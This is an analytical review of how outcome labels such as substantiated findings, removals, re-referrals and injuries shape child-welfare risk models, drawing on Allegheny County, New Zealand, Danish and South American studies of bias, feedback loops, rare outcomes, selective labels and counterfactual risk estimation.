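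The label can also change when families' behaviour does not. Findings of emotional abuse fell from 7,992 in the nine months to March 2014 to 6,326 in the nine months to March 2015, and findings of neglect fell from 3,510 to 2,695. Referrals from outside the agency remained stable, as did findings of other types of abuse. A model trained on the earlier period would have predicted too many findings in the later one, even if parents had behaved the same way.

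Past findings also make new ones more likely. New Zealand's agency already flagged babies born to mothers who had lost earlier children to care. If staff removed such a baby at birth, they recorded a new finding, which the model would count as a successful prediction. Keddell adds that an earlier finding may also make workers more cautious. *Using family network data in child protection services* (2019) describes another model, which left out the number of earlier referrals that staff had sent for investigation to try to limit this feedback loop. The model kept earlier findings and interventions as predictors, so this can have removed only part of the loop.

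Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis (2023), in *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand*, report that Māori, the country's indigenous people, made up 69% of the children in the top 5% of scores from the newborn model, compared with 61% of those known to have been maltreated by age two. They treat this as a sign that the model picks out too many Māori children. However, the 61% also comes from official records. The true share would be lower, and the excess larger, if officials overlooked maltreatment in other families, but the excess could disappear if they overlooked it among Māori.

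In 2014, officials proposed a two-year study to see whether children with high scores came to harm, according to ANZSOG's *Governing by Algorithm* (2022), a teaching case from a school of government. The study did not go ahead. It would have tested the forecasts on new children, but if the researchers had again used substantiated findings to measure harm, it could not have tested how accurately those findings reflect maltreatment.

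### How much maltreatment the records catch

Estimating s requires a count of maltreated children that includes those the agency never substantiated. The best American attempt is the National Incidence Study. For its fourth round, in 2005 and 2006, researchers asked police officers, teachers, doctors and other professionals about maltreated children they had come across, whether or not anyone had reported them. Mumpower and McClelland (2014), in *A signal detection theory analysis of racial and ethnic disproportionality*, combined the study's national estimates with California's records for 2010. The table gives rates per 1,000 children, with maltreatment defined as abuse or neglect that had harmed or endangered the child.

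| | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 39.6 | 47.6 | 116.7 |
| With a substantiated finding | 7.4 | 9.6 | 22.6 |
| Maltreated but without a finding | 21.2 | 20.6 | 27.0 |
| All maltreated children | 28.6 | 30.2 | 49.6 |
| Estimated s | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

Black children were about 3.1 times as likely as white children to have a substantiated finding. This ratio reflects two estimated differences. Maltreatment was about 1.7 times as common among Black children, and the agency was about 1.8 times as likely to record it when it occurred. A model calibrated to these findings would therefore overstate the real difference in maltreatment. Although the agency recorded a larger share of maltreatment among Black children, more Black children than white children per 1,000 were maltreated without a finding.

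These estimates are rough. Mumpower and McClelland had to apply national maltreatment rates to California, and the count missed children whose maltreatment no professional had noticed. They also treated every finding as correct, which amounts to setting f at zero. Their "false positives" are unsubstantiated referrals, not false findings. If 0.5% of Black children who were not maltreated had a false finding, nearly five of the 22.6 findings per 1,000 would be wrong, and the estimate of s would fall from 0.46 to 0.36.

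The result also depends on what counts as maltreatment. Under a stricter standard that includes only children already harmed, s rises to 0.59 for white children and 0.94 for Black children. These figures are probably too high, since California's findings include children who were in danger but not yet hurt. Researchers have not settled on a definition after more than a century of work, according to *Aligning a Household-Level Service Array Through a Jurisdiction-Wide Child Maltreatment Prevention Effort*, a 2025 plan for a new prevention model.

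### Need or unequal treatment

Researchers disagree about how much of the racial gap in agency records reflects greater need among Black children. Drake, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues compared the Black–white gap in reports with gaps in measures that child welfare agencies do not produce. These covered social risks, such as child poverty and teenage births, and harms, such as infant deaths, very premature births and killings of children. The gap in reports was smaller than the gaps in both the risk and the harm measures, whereas it should have been unusually large if agencies were singling out Black families. The team found no evidence that people overreported Black children relative to these measures.

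This is good evidence against the idea that racial bias alone produces the gap in reports. But the gap in poverty may overstate the gap in reports that we should expect without bias. Suppose that 30% of children in one group and 10% in another are poor, and that maltreatment affects 20% of poor children and 5% of others. The first group's poverty rate is 3 times the second's, but its maltreatment rate is only about 1.5 times as high (9.5% against 6.5%). If children in the first group were reported at twice the rate of those in the second, the gap in reports would be smaller than the gap in poverty but still larger than the gap in maltreatment. Deaths are a better comparison, although many infants die for reasons unrelated to their parents' care.

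Poverty can bias findings. Keddell describes an Israeli experiment in which practitioners read the same case with different details about the family. When the risk was ambiguous, they recommended removing the child in 20.4% of cases if the family was poor and 3.3% if it was better off. If workers respond this way to real families, adjusting for income will remove some unequal treatment from the measured racial gap, along with the difference in need.

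Drake and colleagues also found that, in recent years, reported Black children were less likely than reported white children to have a finding. This does not rule out bias by investigators, because the rate of findings also depends on which families callers report. In the table of groups A and B, staff treat both groups alike, yet 47% of reported children in group A have a finding, compared with 39% in group B. The rate is lower in group B because callers report more of its safe families. Investigators could be somewhat harsher toward group B and still substantiate a smaller share of its reports.

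In a Texas study of substantiation decisions from 2003 to 2005, whether race predicted substantiation depended on which factors the researchers adjusted for (Dettlaff et al., 2011). Race was not a predictor after they accounted for family income, the child's age, the parents' age and marital status, region, and the source and type of report, according to the Canadian Child Welfare Research Portal's *Research Watch*. Youth Today's *The Influence of Race, Income, and Risk on the Substantiation Decision* (2011) reports that race became a stronger predictor when they added the caseworker's risk score. Among families whom caseworkers had rated as equally risky, Black families were more likely to have a report substantiated.

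Dettlaff took this as evidence of racial bias. It could mean that workers had a lower threshold for substantiating cases against Black families, or that they considered dangers the score did not capture and that were more common in Black families' cases. Drake and colleagues object that other writers have overgeneralized from a single state's old data and from a result that appears only when the model includes the risk score. Their caution is reasonable, especially since the score is a caseworker's judgment. But omitting the score does not give the right answer either, because the remaining variables provide little information about how much danger a child was in.

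In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (2024), Baron, Doyle, Emanuel, Hull and Ryan tried to compare children who were actually in equal danger. They used more than 200,000 allegations that the agency had assigned to call screeners and investigators more or less at random. Random assignment gives each worker a similar mix of cases, so differences between workers' decisions come from the workers and not from the families. It also helps the researchers estimate how many removed children would have been maltreated at home, because the cases of workers who rarely remove children show what happens when nearly all children stay home.

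Baron and colleagues found that a call about a Black child was 55% more likely to lead to foster care than a call about a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Screeners accounted for up to 19% of this gap and investigators for the rest. The gap was concentrated among children who did face future maltreatment, which suggests that agencies may be leaving white children in dangerous homes. *Racial Discrimination in Child Protection* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023), which covered only what happened after an investigation began, put the gap at 1.7 percentage points, or 50%, and found that white investigators accounted for all of it. *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) later found a gap in the same direction across the country.

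This design handles differences in need better than adjusting for income does. But it measures removal rather than substantiation, and researchers can count future maltreatment only if it comes to someone's attention. In *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues found that the race investigators recorded differed from self-reported race for 8–9% of Black and white children. These errors hid about 24% of the unequal treatment. Studies that rely on agencies' race records, including the one by Drake and colleagues, may therefore also understate unequal treatment.

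The two accounts imply different values in the label equation. The invented figures below give group B the values used earlier for group A, changing one quantity at a time.

| What differs in group B | Label rate, A | Label rate, B | Ratio of labels | Ratio of true maltreatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More maltreatment (p = 18%) | 4.9% | 8.0% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| More real cases recorded (s = 0.6) | 4.9% | 6.9% | 1.4 | 1 |
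| More false findings (f = 0.03) | 4.9% | 6.7% | 1.4 | 1 |

The first row corresponds to the argument from need. A model trained on these labels would correctly score group B higher but would understate the difference. If people also report too few of group B's maltreated children, as the comparison with outside measures might suggest, s would be lower in group B and the model would understate the group's risk further.

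If Baron and colleagues' results for removal also hold for substantiation, they fit the second row best. The extra interventions fall mainly on children in real danger, so the groups differ mainly in s. Lowering group B's scores would then make the groups more equal by missing more maltreated children in group B. Raising group A's scores would instead find more of the children the agency now overlooks. In the third row, lowering group B's scores would be the right correction, because the extra findings are against families who did nothing wrong.

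A real county could combine all three. The California estimates point to differences in both p and s, and neither side of the dispute has measured f. This evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that s and f are equal for all families, but it doesn't give a developer the numbers needed to correct the label.

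## Removal, repeat reports and serious injury as outcomes

Developers who don't use substantiation as the outcome mostly choose a new referral, removal from home, or a death or serious injury. Records of referrals come from neighbors and teachers, records of removals from caseworkers and judges, and records of deaths and serious injuries from doctors and coroners. The table gives rates for Allegheny County. The rates of new referrals and removals are the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' figures for children in referrals from 2010 to 2014. The rate of deaths and near-deaths comes from *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025), which followed 52,520 children born in the county from 2012 to 2015.

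| Outcome | How often | What it misses | Whom it may overstate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New referral | 49% within two years | Harm that nobody reports | Families that others watch closely or report out of spite |
| Removal from home | 9% within two years | Harm that the agency overlooks or deals with at home | Families that the agency treats more severely |
| Death or near-death from violence, accident or maltreatment | 0.18% by age three | Most abuse and nearly all neglect | Families that suffer accidents |

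### Why Allegheny County dropped repeat reports

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services argued in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) that a new referral, one of the two outcomes in Version 1 of the AFST, was independent of its child welfare system because referrals come from the community. Callers do not work for that system, but a call is weak evidence of harm. For example, one parent in a custody dispute may report the other every few weeks.

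Vaithianathan and colleagues gave this as one reason for dropping re-referral from Version 2. Another was that Black children are more overrepresented among referrals than at any later stage. Screeners also felt that cases with high re-referral scores often did not need investigation. When the team compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral score added no information beyond the removal score.

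New referrals also depend on reporting law. In late 2014, Pennsylvania expanded its rules on who must report suspected maltreatment and changed its definitions of maltreatment, and the number of reports rose. The re-referral model had an AUC of 0.73 for all years but 0.68 for referrals made in early 2014. The two-year outcome period for those referrals included the change in law. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services found no similar drop in the removal model.

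### How independent a court makes the record

The county defends removal as an outcome measure by calling it "reasonably independent" of its own agency, because a judge decides whether a child goes into care, and lawyers represent the parents, the child and the county. Vaithianathan and colleagues used the same argument for Hello Baby, a voluntary support program for families of newborns in Allegheny County. The program's model predicts removal before a child's third birthday.

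Court review makes removal a better label than an investigator's finding in one respect. A judge can send a child home if the evidence is poor, which lowers f in the label equation, the chance that a child in no danger gets the label. But a judge cannot raise s, the chance that a child in danger gets it, because the court sees only the children the agency brings to it. If a caseworker decides that a bruised child can stay at home, no judge reviews that decision, and the child gets a 0 in the training data. Baron and colleagues found that the racial gap in removals was concentrated among children who faced future maltreatment. If so, much of the gap comes from children whom agencies leave at home and whose cases never reach a court.

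Agencies also remove children for reasons other than maltreatment. *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk* (Gorham, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) lists a parent's imprisonment, a child's severe illness or behavioral problems, and parents giving up a child voluntarily. The study's model covers 31,518 children on Medicaid in two Ohio counties. It identifies placements by a change in a child's Medicaid category, a measure that includes adoption and care by relatives as well as foster care. Of these children, 327 (1%) had a placement.

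Gorham and colleagues checked for racial bias by comparing how well their models ranked Black and white children. The simplest model, which left out race, did worse for Black children. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, did about equally well for both groups. Only 43 Black children had a placement, so the test could easily have missed a difference. It also judged the rankings against recorded placements, so it could not detect bias in the placements themselves. Nationally, Black children made up 14% of all children in 2022 but 21% of those entering foster care.

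Because of these limits, how Allegheny County describes the AFST's outcome matters. Its 2024 summary describes the outcome as a judge's order to remove a child, but its current web page describes it as a child "experiencing harm."

The probability of removal can be higher or lower than the probability of harm. Suppose that a model correctly gives 100 children a 30% probability of removal. The agency removes 30 of them, of whom 25 were in danger, and another 20 suffer harm at home. The probability of harm is then 45%. Now suppose that all 30 removed children were in danger, but 10 of them were in care because a parent was in jail and no relative could take them. Those 10 removals would not indicate maltreatment, because the danger came from the parent's absence.

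A parent who reads "harm" on that page has no reason to ask how the county decides which children to remove, even though that decision determines what the model learns. The county may be using the word as shorthand for the public.

### How a score can create its own evidence

A removal model can also change the records that developers use to train the next model. If high scores lead to more investigations, and those investigations lead to removals, the next model will give similar families even higher scores.

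In a hypothetical county, the agency receives referrals about 1,000 children in the East district and 1,000 in the West, and the two groups are equally safe. In each district, it removes a tenth of the children it investigates and none of the others. At first it investigates 50% of referrals from the East and 40% from the West. A model fitted to all the referrals therefore gives children in the East a 5% probability of removal and children in the West 4%. Screeners respond by investigating more children in the East and fewer in the West.

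| | Investigated, East | Investigated, West | Removed, East | Removed, West | AUC using district alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 500 | 400 | 50 | 40 | 0.53 |
| After the model | 600 | 300 | 60 | 30 | 0.59 |

A retrained model would now give 6% and 3%. Its AUC would also be higher, although the children are still equally safe. In *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, a study of a Danish removal model, Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024) warn that because caseworkers' decisions produce the label, retraining may seem to improve the model's predictions without making it any better at detecting maltreatment.

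The AFST has some protection from this loop. Its developers fitted the removal model only to children whom staff had screened in. In the invented county, this would break the loop because the agency removes a tenth of investigated children in both districts. However, the training data would then exclude children whom nobody investigated. Allegheny County also hides the score from investigators. The loop cannot have affected the training data for Version 2, because the developers stopped counting outcomes on July 31, 2016, just before the county launched the tool.

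A model trained on cases from after the launch would be more exposed to the score's own effects. When the score prompts an investigation, that investigation adds an entry to the family's file, and the longer file can raise the score at the next referral. The next investigator also sees the file and may treat the family's history as a reason for concern.

The feedback loop can also lower scores. Hello Baby uses its scores to offer intensive help. If that help works, fewer high-scoring children will go into care, and a retrained model will give families like theirs lower probabilities. The county could then withdraw help from families who still need it. Keeping a record of who received help would let developers check for this effect, but they would still have to estimate what would have happened without the help.

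### An outcome that was easy to predict

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) gives the fullest account of how a poor choice of outcome can affect a whole system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard audited the South American model described earlier on behalf of the ministry responsible for it, and do not name the country. The model combines 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including school, census and criminal records, to score 3.9 million children. Each month it produces priority lists for childhood offices in pilot municipalities, with suggested alerts for children in the 95th percentile of estimated risk.

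The model estimates how close a child is to one administrative intervention, entry into a protection program that involves separation from the family, though officials present the score as the child's risk of vulnerability. The auditors found that the developers chose this outcome from five candidates because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer severe violations of their rights without entering such a program, because the program is full, a judge decides against separation, or the agency never hears of the case.

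Predictability is a poor reason to choose an outcome label. If an agency always removed children from parents with a criminal record, and only from them, a model could predict the agency's decisions almost perfectly, whether or not the agency was removing the right children.

The auditors measured disparities by dividing each group's rate of high-risk predictions by that of a reference group. The ratio was 0.77 for children aged 3 or younger and 1.8 for those aged 14 to 17. It was 1.0 for indigenous children and 0.78 for others, even though the developers had deliberately excluded indigenous status from the model. Children with national citizenship received high-risk predictions at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children.

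These ratios do not show which predictions were wrong. Teenagers may really have a higher chance of separation, as they do in Denmark, where most removals involve teenagers or newborns. The higher scores for indigenous children could reflect greater danger, more state intervention, or both. The low scores for foreign children are easier to interpret as underestimates of danger, because many migrant children lack a national identification number and so are probably missing from much of the data.

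The model also had faults unrelated to the choice of outcome. The developers excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children without information about their parents, from both training and testing, but the system scores them anyway. It uses 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. Having any information about the mother doubled the likelihood of a high-risk prediction, while having information about the father was associated with a much lower likelihood. The model also gave large weights to facts that almost never appeared in the data, such as a mother's substance abuse, which was recorded for 0.3% of children. The auditors recommended removing these facts from the model and handling them with explicit rules.

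### Why rare outcomes produce mostly false alarms

Deaths and critical injuries are the outcomes that agencies most want to prevent, and they are less open to dispute than removals. New York City's "severe harm" is a compromise, since it still requires a substantiated allegation. Deaths and critical injuries are also rare. Denmark, with more than a million children, had five child homicides in 2019. Between April 2010 and February 2015, the Allegheny team found only 21 children who were killed or critically injured by maltreatment more than 50 days after a referral. Staff had screened out 10 of those referrals, which is a strong reason to want a better screening method, but 21 cases are far too few to estimate the weights of a hundred predictors.

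Even a good model of a rare outcome will mostly flag children who never experience it. The share of flagged cases that are correct depends on three quantities. Let q be the prevalence, meaning the share of children who have the outcome, t the sensitivity, meaning the share of those children whom the model flags, and r the false positive rate. Then

share correct = t·q / (t·q + r·(1 − q))

Suppose an outcome affects 0.5% of children, and a model has a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%. Among 100,000 children, 500 have the outcome and the model flags 250 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,500 children, or 4,975. Of the 5,225 flags, 250 are correct, or about 4.8%. To make half the flags correct without losing sensitivity, the developers would have to reduce the false positive rate from 5% to 0.25%.

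The next table keeps the same sensitivity and false positive rate and changes only the outcome. The 0.5% rate is invented, and the others are from Allegheny County.

| Outcome | Prevalence | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| New referral within two years | 49% | 91% |
| Removal within two years, after an investigation | 13% | 60% |
| Removal of a newborn by age three | 1.8% | 16% |
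| Invented rare outcome | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Death or near-death by age three | 0.18% | 1.7% |

Much of the appeal of predicting removal is that it is serious enough to matter and common enough for a model to be right fairly often. In the first version of Allegheny's screening tool, about half of the children in the highest-scoring referrals that staff screened in went into foster care within two years.

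When an outcome is so rare that over 95% of flags are false alarms, false alarms almost entirely determine each group's share of the flags. Suppose the 100,000 children belong to two equal-sized groups with the same rate of harm and the same sensitivity, but the false positive rate is 7% in one group and 3% in the other. The model still flags 5,225 children, and 69% of them belong to the first group.

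The South American model shows how a high AUC can hide this problem. It predicts whether children will be separated from their families, which happens to about 3 in every 1,000. Its developers reported an AUC of 0.94, but at the threshold for alerts it detected 73% of the children who were later separated. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the AUC is a reason to trust the system, but that the detection rate is a reason not to rely on it alone.

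The detection rate is better than they suggest, since choosing 5% of children at random would find only 5% of the separations. It is more worrying that, by the formula, if alerts go to the top 5% of children, only about 4.4% of the alerts identify a child on course for separation. That error rate may be acceptable if an alert leads to an offer of help, but not if officials treat it as a finding about the parents.

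Medical records can make the problem worse if the model flags too many children. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* describes a model that uses insurance claims to predict abuse or neglect in children aged ten and younger. It flagged 98.5% of the children with the outcome and about 90% of those without it, and its overall accuracy was 74.8%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the children in the test had the outcome, so flagging every child would have been about as accurate. In a population where 0.5% of children had the outcome, the model would do little better than choosing children at random.

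### Testing removal scores against injuries

Developers train models to predict removal because it is common enough to train on. In response to the complaint that such a model predicts only what the system will do, they check whether children with high scores are also more likely to suffer harm that the agency did not record. They call this check external validation.

For the AFST, the outside records came from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use, whether their insurance is public or private. Among children with the highest score from Version 1's removal model, 3.14% had a hospital visit for a physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those with the lowest score, a ratio of 17. For accidental falls, the figures were 5.25% and 3.79%, a ratio of 1.4. This difference is encouraging, because if the score only identified accident-prone children or frequent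 hospital visitors, the ratio for falls should have been about as high.

But this comparison used each child's highest score ever and hospital visits from as far back as 2002, so some of the assaults may have caused the referral that produced the score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services also compared scores from the two years before the hospital visit, which avoids this problem. Children who later came in after an assault still had a higher average score than children who came in after a fall (15.0 against 12.0), but the difference is much less dramatic than a ratio of 17.

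A later study, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in August 2020, found that 14.5% of referred children in the top 5% of scores had a hospital visit for an injury, compared with 4.9% of those in the bottom half. For injuries that doctors linked to abuse, the figures were 2.0% and 0.2%. As a check, the researchers also looked at cancer, which no one would expect a risk of removal to cause, and found no association with the scores. AUT's *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk*, an announcement from the lead developer's university, presented the study as confirming the value of such tools.

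The Hello Baby model did well in the same kind of test, with an AUC of 0.93. The county gives priority to the 5% of newborns with the highest scores. In the test data, 19.9% of this group went into care by age three, and they accounted for 54% of all removals by that age. The published article reverses the usual names for these two measures. Children in the priority group were also 5.5 times as likely as other children to die or nearly die from violence, an accident or maltreatment. The ratio was about 3 when the group instead consisted of randomly chosen families on Medicaid, or of teenage mothers.

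The ratio of 5.5 is less impressive than it sounds. The published rates imply that about 93 children in the whole cohort had one of these outcomes, and only about 21 of them were in the priority group. Less than 1% of that group died or nearly died, and more than three-quarters of the cases occurred in families the county would not have given priority. The developers also excluded from the training data children who died during the follow-up period, because they could no longer be removed from home. This was reasonable for a model of removals, but it meant that the model learned nothing from these deaths.

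Rosholm and colleagues checked their Danish model against a much wider range of outcomes. They used 173,044 referrals from April 2016 to December 2017 and predicted removal within four months, the time the law allows for an investigation. Removal followed 3.6% of referrals. The best model had an AUC of 0.873 with everything in the national registers, and 0.859 with only the information that caseworkers may legally use. A model with only seven variables reached about 0.82. Six of the seven recorded the child's earlier referrals, services and removals, so the researchers could predict the agency's next decision fairly well from its previous ones.

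Children with high scores did worse in many other ways in 2018. The odds that police would charge a child aged 15 or over with an offense were 8.4 times as high in the top fifth of scores as in the bottom fifth, and the odds of being a victim of crime were 5.9 times as high. Illness, fractures, bad teeth and unauthorized absence from school also became more common as scores rose. Rosholm and colleagues found much the same pattern among children for whom the agency had done nothing in the first four months, so any harm from removal itself does not explain it.

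These results show that the model identifies children in difficulty, but not all of their difficulties point to abuse. Many Danish removals involve teenagers, who may get into trouble with the police for reasons unrelated to maltreatment. Fractures are closer to what the model is supposed to detect, but 18.3% of removed children had one in 2017, compared with 15.2% of other referred children. Rosholm and colleagues stress that they cannot claim to predict maltreatment directly. When they published, Danish caseworkers were not using this or any similar model.

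They also looked for cases that caseworkers had missed, which they defined as those where the agency did nothing within four months of a referral but intervened in the following eight. More than 60% of the children the agency removed in those eight months had scored in the top fifth at referral. The model's scores may have reflected danger that the caseworkers overlooked. But the evidence of a mistake is a later decision by the same agency, and some families may have been coping at referral and got worse afterwards.

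Passing an injury test does not show that removal is the best label, either, because a model trained on a different label can also identify families in serious trouble. In *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein tested a New Zealand model that predicted substantiated maltreatment and found that its scores were also associated with child deaths.

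### What injury records can reveal about racial bias

A correlation between the scores and injuries shows that the scores contain some information about harm, but it cannot show that they are equally accurate for every group. In the invented figures below, each group has 1,000 children, 100 of whom suffer an injury.

| Group | High score | Of these, injured | Low score | Of these, injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
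| A | 100 | 30 (30%) | 900 | 70 (8%) |
| B | 300 | 60 (20%) | 700 | 40 (6%) |

With the groups combined, 22.5% of high-scoring children and 6.9% of low-scoring children would have injuries, and the scores would pass the test. They would also pass within each group. Yet the model gives three times as many high scores to group B, where injuries are no more common. Detecting this requires comparing injury rates between groups among children with the same score.

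For Version 2 of the AFST, Vaithianathan and colleagues compared the odds of a hospital visit after a high-risk referral with the odds after other referrals, separately for Black children and other children. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the score did not help predict hospital visits.

| Hospital visit after the referral | Odds ratio, Black children | Odds ratio, other children |
|---|---|---|
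| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The score was less strongly associated with injuries among Black children, and for the first three rows the margins of error do not overlap. These ratios could arise if the model gave high scores to too many Black children who were safe, as it does to group B in the example, or low scores to too many who were in danger. Odds ratios alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but injury rates for each group at each score would. The first explanation would be a reason to lower some Black children's scores, and the second would be a reason to raise others.

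The developers saw no strong correlation between the scores and cancer, which is accurate for all children together. Among children who were not Black, however, a high-risk referral was associated with higher odds of a cancer visit, and the odds ratio of 1.68 was larger than the one for abusive injury. With so few cancer cases, this may be chance. It could also mean that high-scoring families in this group were more likely than others to take their children to this particular hospital. That would also explain some of their higher odds ratios for injury, and the score's advantage among these children would be smaller than it appears.

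Hospital records can also be biased. *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012) studied 260,294 English hospital admissions of children under five with a fracture or a head or neck injury. Doctors had recorded signs of maltreatment in only 3.2% of them. A researcher who counts every injury is therefore counting mostly accidents, which may be more common in crowded or badly maintained homes. Counting only the injuries that doctors attribute to abuse has the same problem as using substantiation, because doctors may be quicker to suspect some parents than others.

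Even so, doctors' records are useful because they do not depend on the agency's decisions. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child protection algorithm, used outside data on children's health to judge whether the tool changed how much harm children suffered. An agency that trains its model on removals could do the same, as long as it reports the results separately for each group.

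## Outcomes seen only for investigated children

An agency normally removes a child only after investigating the family. When a screener closes a referral without an investigation, the file shows no removal, even if an investigation would have led to one. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which records contain an outcome only for cases on which someone chose to act. The best-known example is bail, where, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a court cannot learn whether a jailed defendant would have skipped trial. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a framework for outcome labels that stand in for something else, lists foster care placement as another example.

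Some children are removed from home after a referral about them is closed, presumably because a later call led to an investigation, but these removals do not show what an investigation of the first call would have found.

The AFST's developers recognized the problem. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the ideal data would come from referrals that led to no investigation, services or removal. Researchers who predict hospital readmissions can use data on patients who received no follow-up care, but no child welfare agency has equivalent data. The AFST's removal model instead estimates P(Y | X, investigated), where Y is removal and X is the set of recorded predictors. The county uses the model to score every GPS referral, including the roughly half that screeners would have closed.

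Missing outcomes for closed referrals can bias a model because these referrals may differ from investigated ones with the same records. Screeners also hear the call, which gives them information the records lack. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* points out that what the caller tells them is relevant to the decision, and that the county does not expect them to follow the score in every case.

### An unrecorded warning sign

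Suppose 1,000 referrals have identical records. In 200 of them, the screener hears a warning sign that the software has no field for, such as a caller's description of how a child reacts to a parent's voice. Screeners investigate all 200 of these, plus 200 of the other 800. An investigation would lead to removal in 30% of the referrals with the warning sign and 5% of those without it. A second group of 1,000 referrals has the same risk, but screeners investigate 600 of them.

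| | Referrals in each group | Removals if the agency investigated all | First group: investigated | First group: removed | Second group: investigated | Second group: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 200 | 60 | 200 | 60 | 200 | 60 |
| No warning sign | 800 | 40 | 200 | 10 | 400 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 400 | 70 (17.5%) | 600 | 80 (13.3%) |

For the first group, the model learns a removal probability of 17.5%, although only 10% of referrals would lead to removal if all were investigated. Testing on held-back data would not reveal this error, because those data would also include only investigated children. For the second group, the model learns a probability of 13.3%. If its predictors include proxies for group membership, it will give the second group lower risk scores.

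Heavier investigation can therefore lower a group's scores. But it also affects the predictors, since more contact with the agency means a longer file and usually a higher score. The net effect depends on the county.

The error in the example is large because the investigation rates, 40% and 60%, differ so much. In Michigan, Baron and colleagues found that screeners investigated 63% of calls about Black children and 58% of calls about white children. With those rates, the model in the example would learn 12.9% and 13.6%, a much smaller gap. The error also depends on how well screeners recognize danger. If they had chosen which referrals to investigate at random, the model would have learned the correct 10% for both groups.

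Missing outcomes also affect fairness audits. An auditor can compare the share of each group that a model flags without knowing any outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, but needs outcomes to calculate a false positive rate. The auditor could fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions. In the first group, a model fitted to investigated referrals would predict 105 removals among the 600 closed referrals, whereas investigating them would have led to 30.

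An audit limited to investigated children also misses unequal treatment at the hotline. Baron and colleagues calculated that Michigan could equalize investigators' treatment of Black and white children by using an algorithm whose removal threshold is about 4% lower for white children. To offset the hotline's unequal treatment as well, the state would have to lower the threshold for white children by another 2%.

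### The risk if the agency does nothing

Investigations, services and removals change what happens next, so even a complete set of outcomes would not show how dangerous it is to close a referral. In the invented figures below, the outcome is a new referral within six months.

| Families | New referral if the agency does nothing | New referral if it investigates | Share investigated | New referrals in the records |
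|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent uses heroin | 40% | 10% | 80% | 16% |
| Parent recently lost a job | 20% | 10% | 10% | 19% |

A model fitted to these records would rank the families with heroin use as safer, so a screener who followed that ranking would close the referrals where an investigation would help most.

The screener needs the counterfactual risk, the probability of harm if the agency does nothing. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) showed how to estimate it from Allegheny County's data in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*. Let Y⁰ be the outcome a child would have if the agency closed the referral. The counterfactual risk is then P(Y⁰ = 1 | X), and estimating it requires three assumptions.

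The first, consistency, means that the recorded outcome of a closed referral is Y⁰, and that investigating one family does not change another family's outcome. The second, exchangeability, means that among referrals with the same records, those the agency closed and those it investigated would have fared equally well if left alone. The third, positivity, means that every kind of referral has some chance of being closed. Developers can drop referrals that fail this last test, since a screener who always investigates them has no need of a score. Under these assumptions,

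P(Y⁰ = 1 | X) = P(Y⁰ = 1 | X, closed) = P(Y = 1 | X, closed)

The first step uses exchangeability and the second uses consistency. Developers can therefore fit the model to closed referrals alone, which Version 2 of the AFST left out. The re-referral model in Version 1 was closer to this design. Removal cannot be the outcome because it requires an investigation. Coston and colleagues instead used a new referral within six months, an outcome that depends on who calls the hotline.

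Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to defend, and no test of the data can confirm it. It fails in the warning-sign example, where screeners closed only referrals without the sign. If the chance of harm with no action had been 30% with the sign and 5% without it, a model fitted to the closed referrals would estimate 5%, half the true overall figure. Coston and colleagues argue that the assumption may be reasonable in Allegheny County because the data capture most of what screeners use, including the type of allegation and the screener's own ratings of risk and danger. Those ratings help, since a screener who hears something alarming will probably record a higher one.

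The correction takes little code, but a developer has to know it is needed. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write a risk model from synthetic hotline records resembling Allegheny's. Zhang and Coston accepted three solutions: fitting the risk model only to closed referrals, including the screening decision as a predictor and setting it to "closed" for every prediction, or giving extra weight to closed referrals of kinds that screeners usually investigate.

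Without guidance, none of 169 responses from the six older models used any of these, while 34 of 150 from the five newer ones did, including 24 from Claude Opus 5.5. Another 86 of the newer models' responses mentioned that decisions affect outcomes but included code that didn't account for it. Nearly all of the newer models' responses were correct once the prompt explained in plain language how investigations affect outcomes and when the agency would use the predictions. An agency that lets an AI system build its model should therefore specify the target itself and check the code.

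### Testing two models on Allegheny's calls

A counterfactual model is hard to test because nobody knows how investigated children would have fared without an investigation. Coston and colleagues addressed this problem with a method called doubly robust estimation.

1. Fit a model to closed referrals that predicts the chance of a new referral, s.
2. Fit another model to all referrals that predicts the chance of an investigation, π.
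3. Give each investigated referral the value s. Give each closed referral the value s + (Y − s) / (1 − π), where Y is 1 if a new referral followed and 0 if not.
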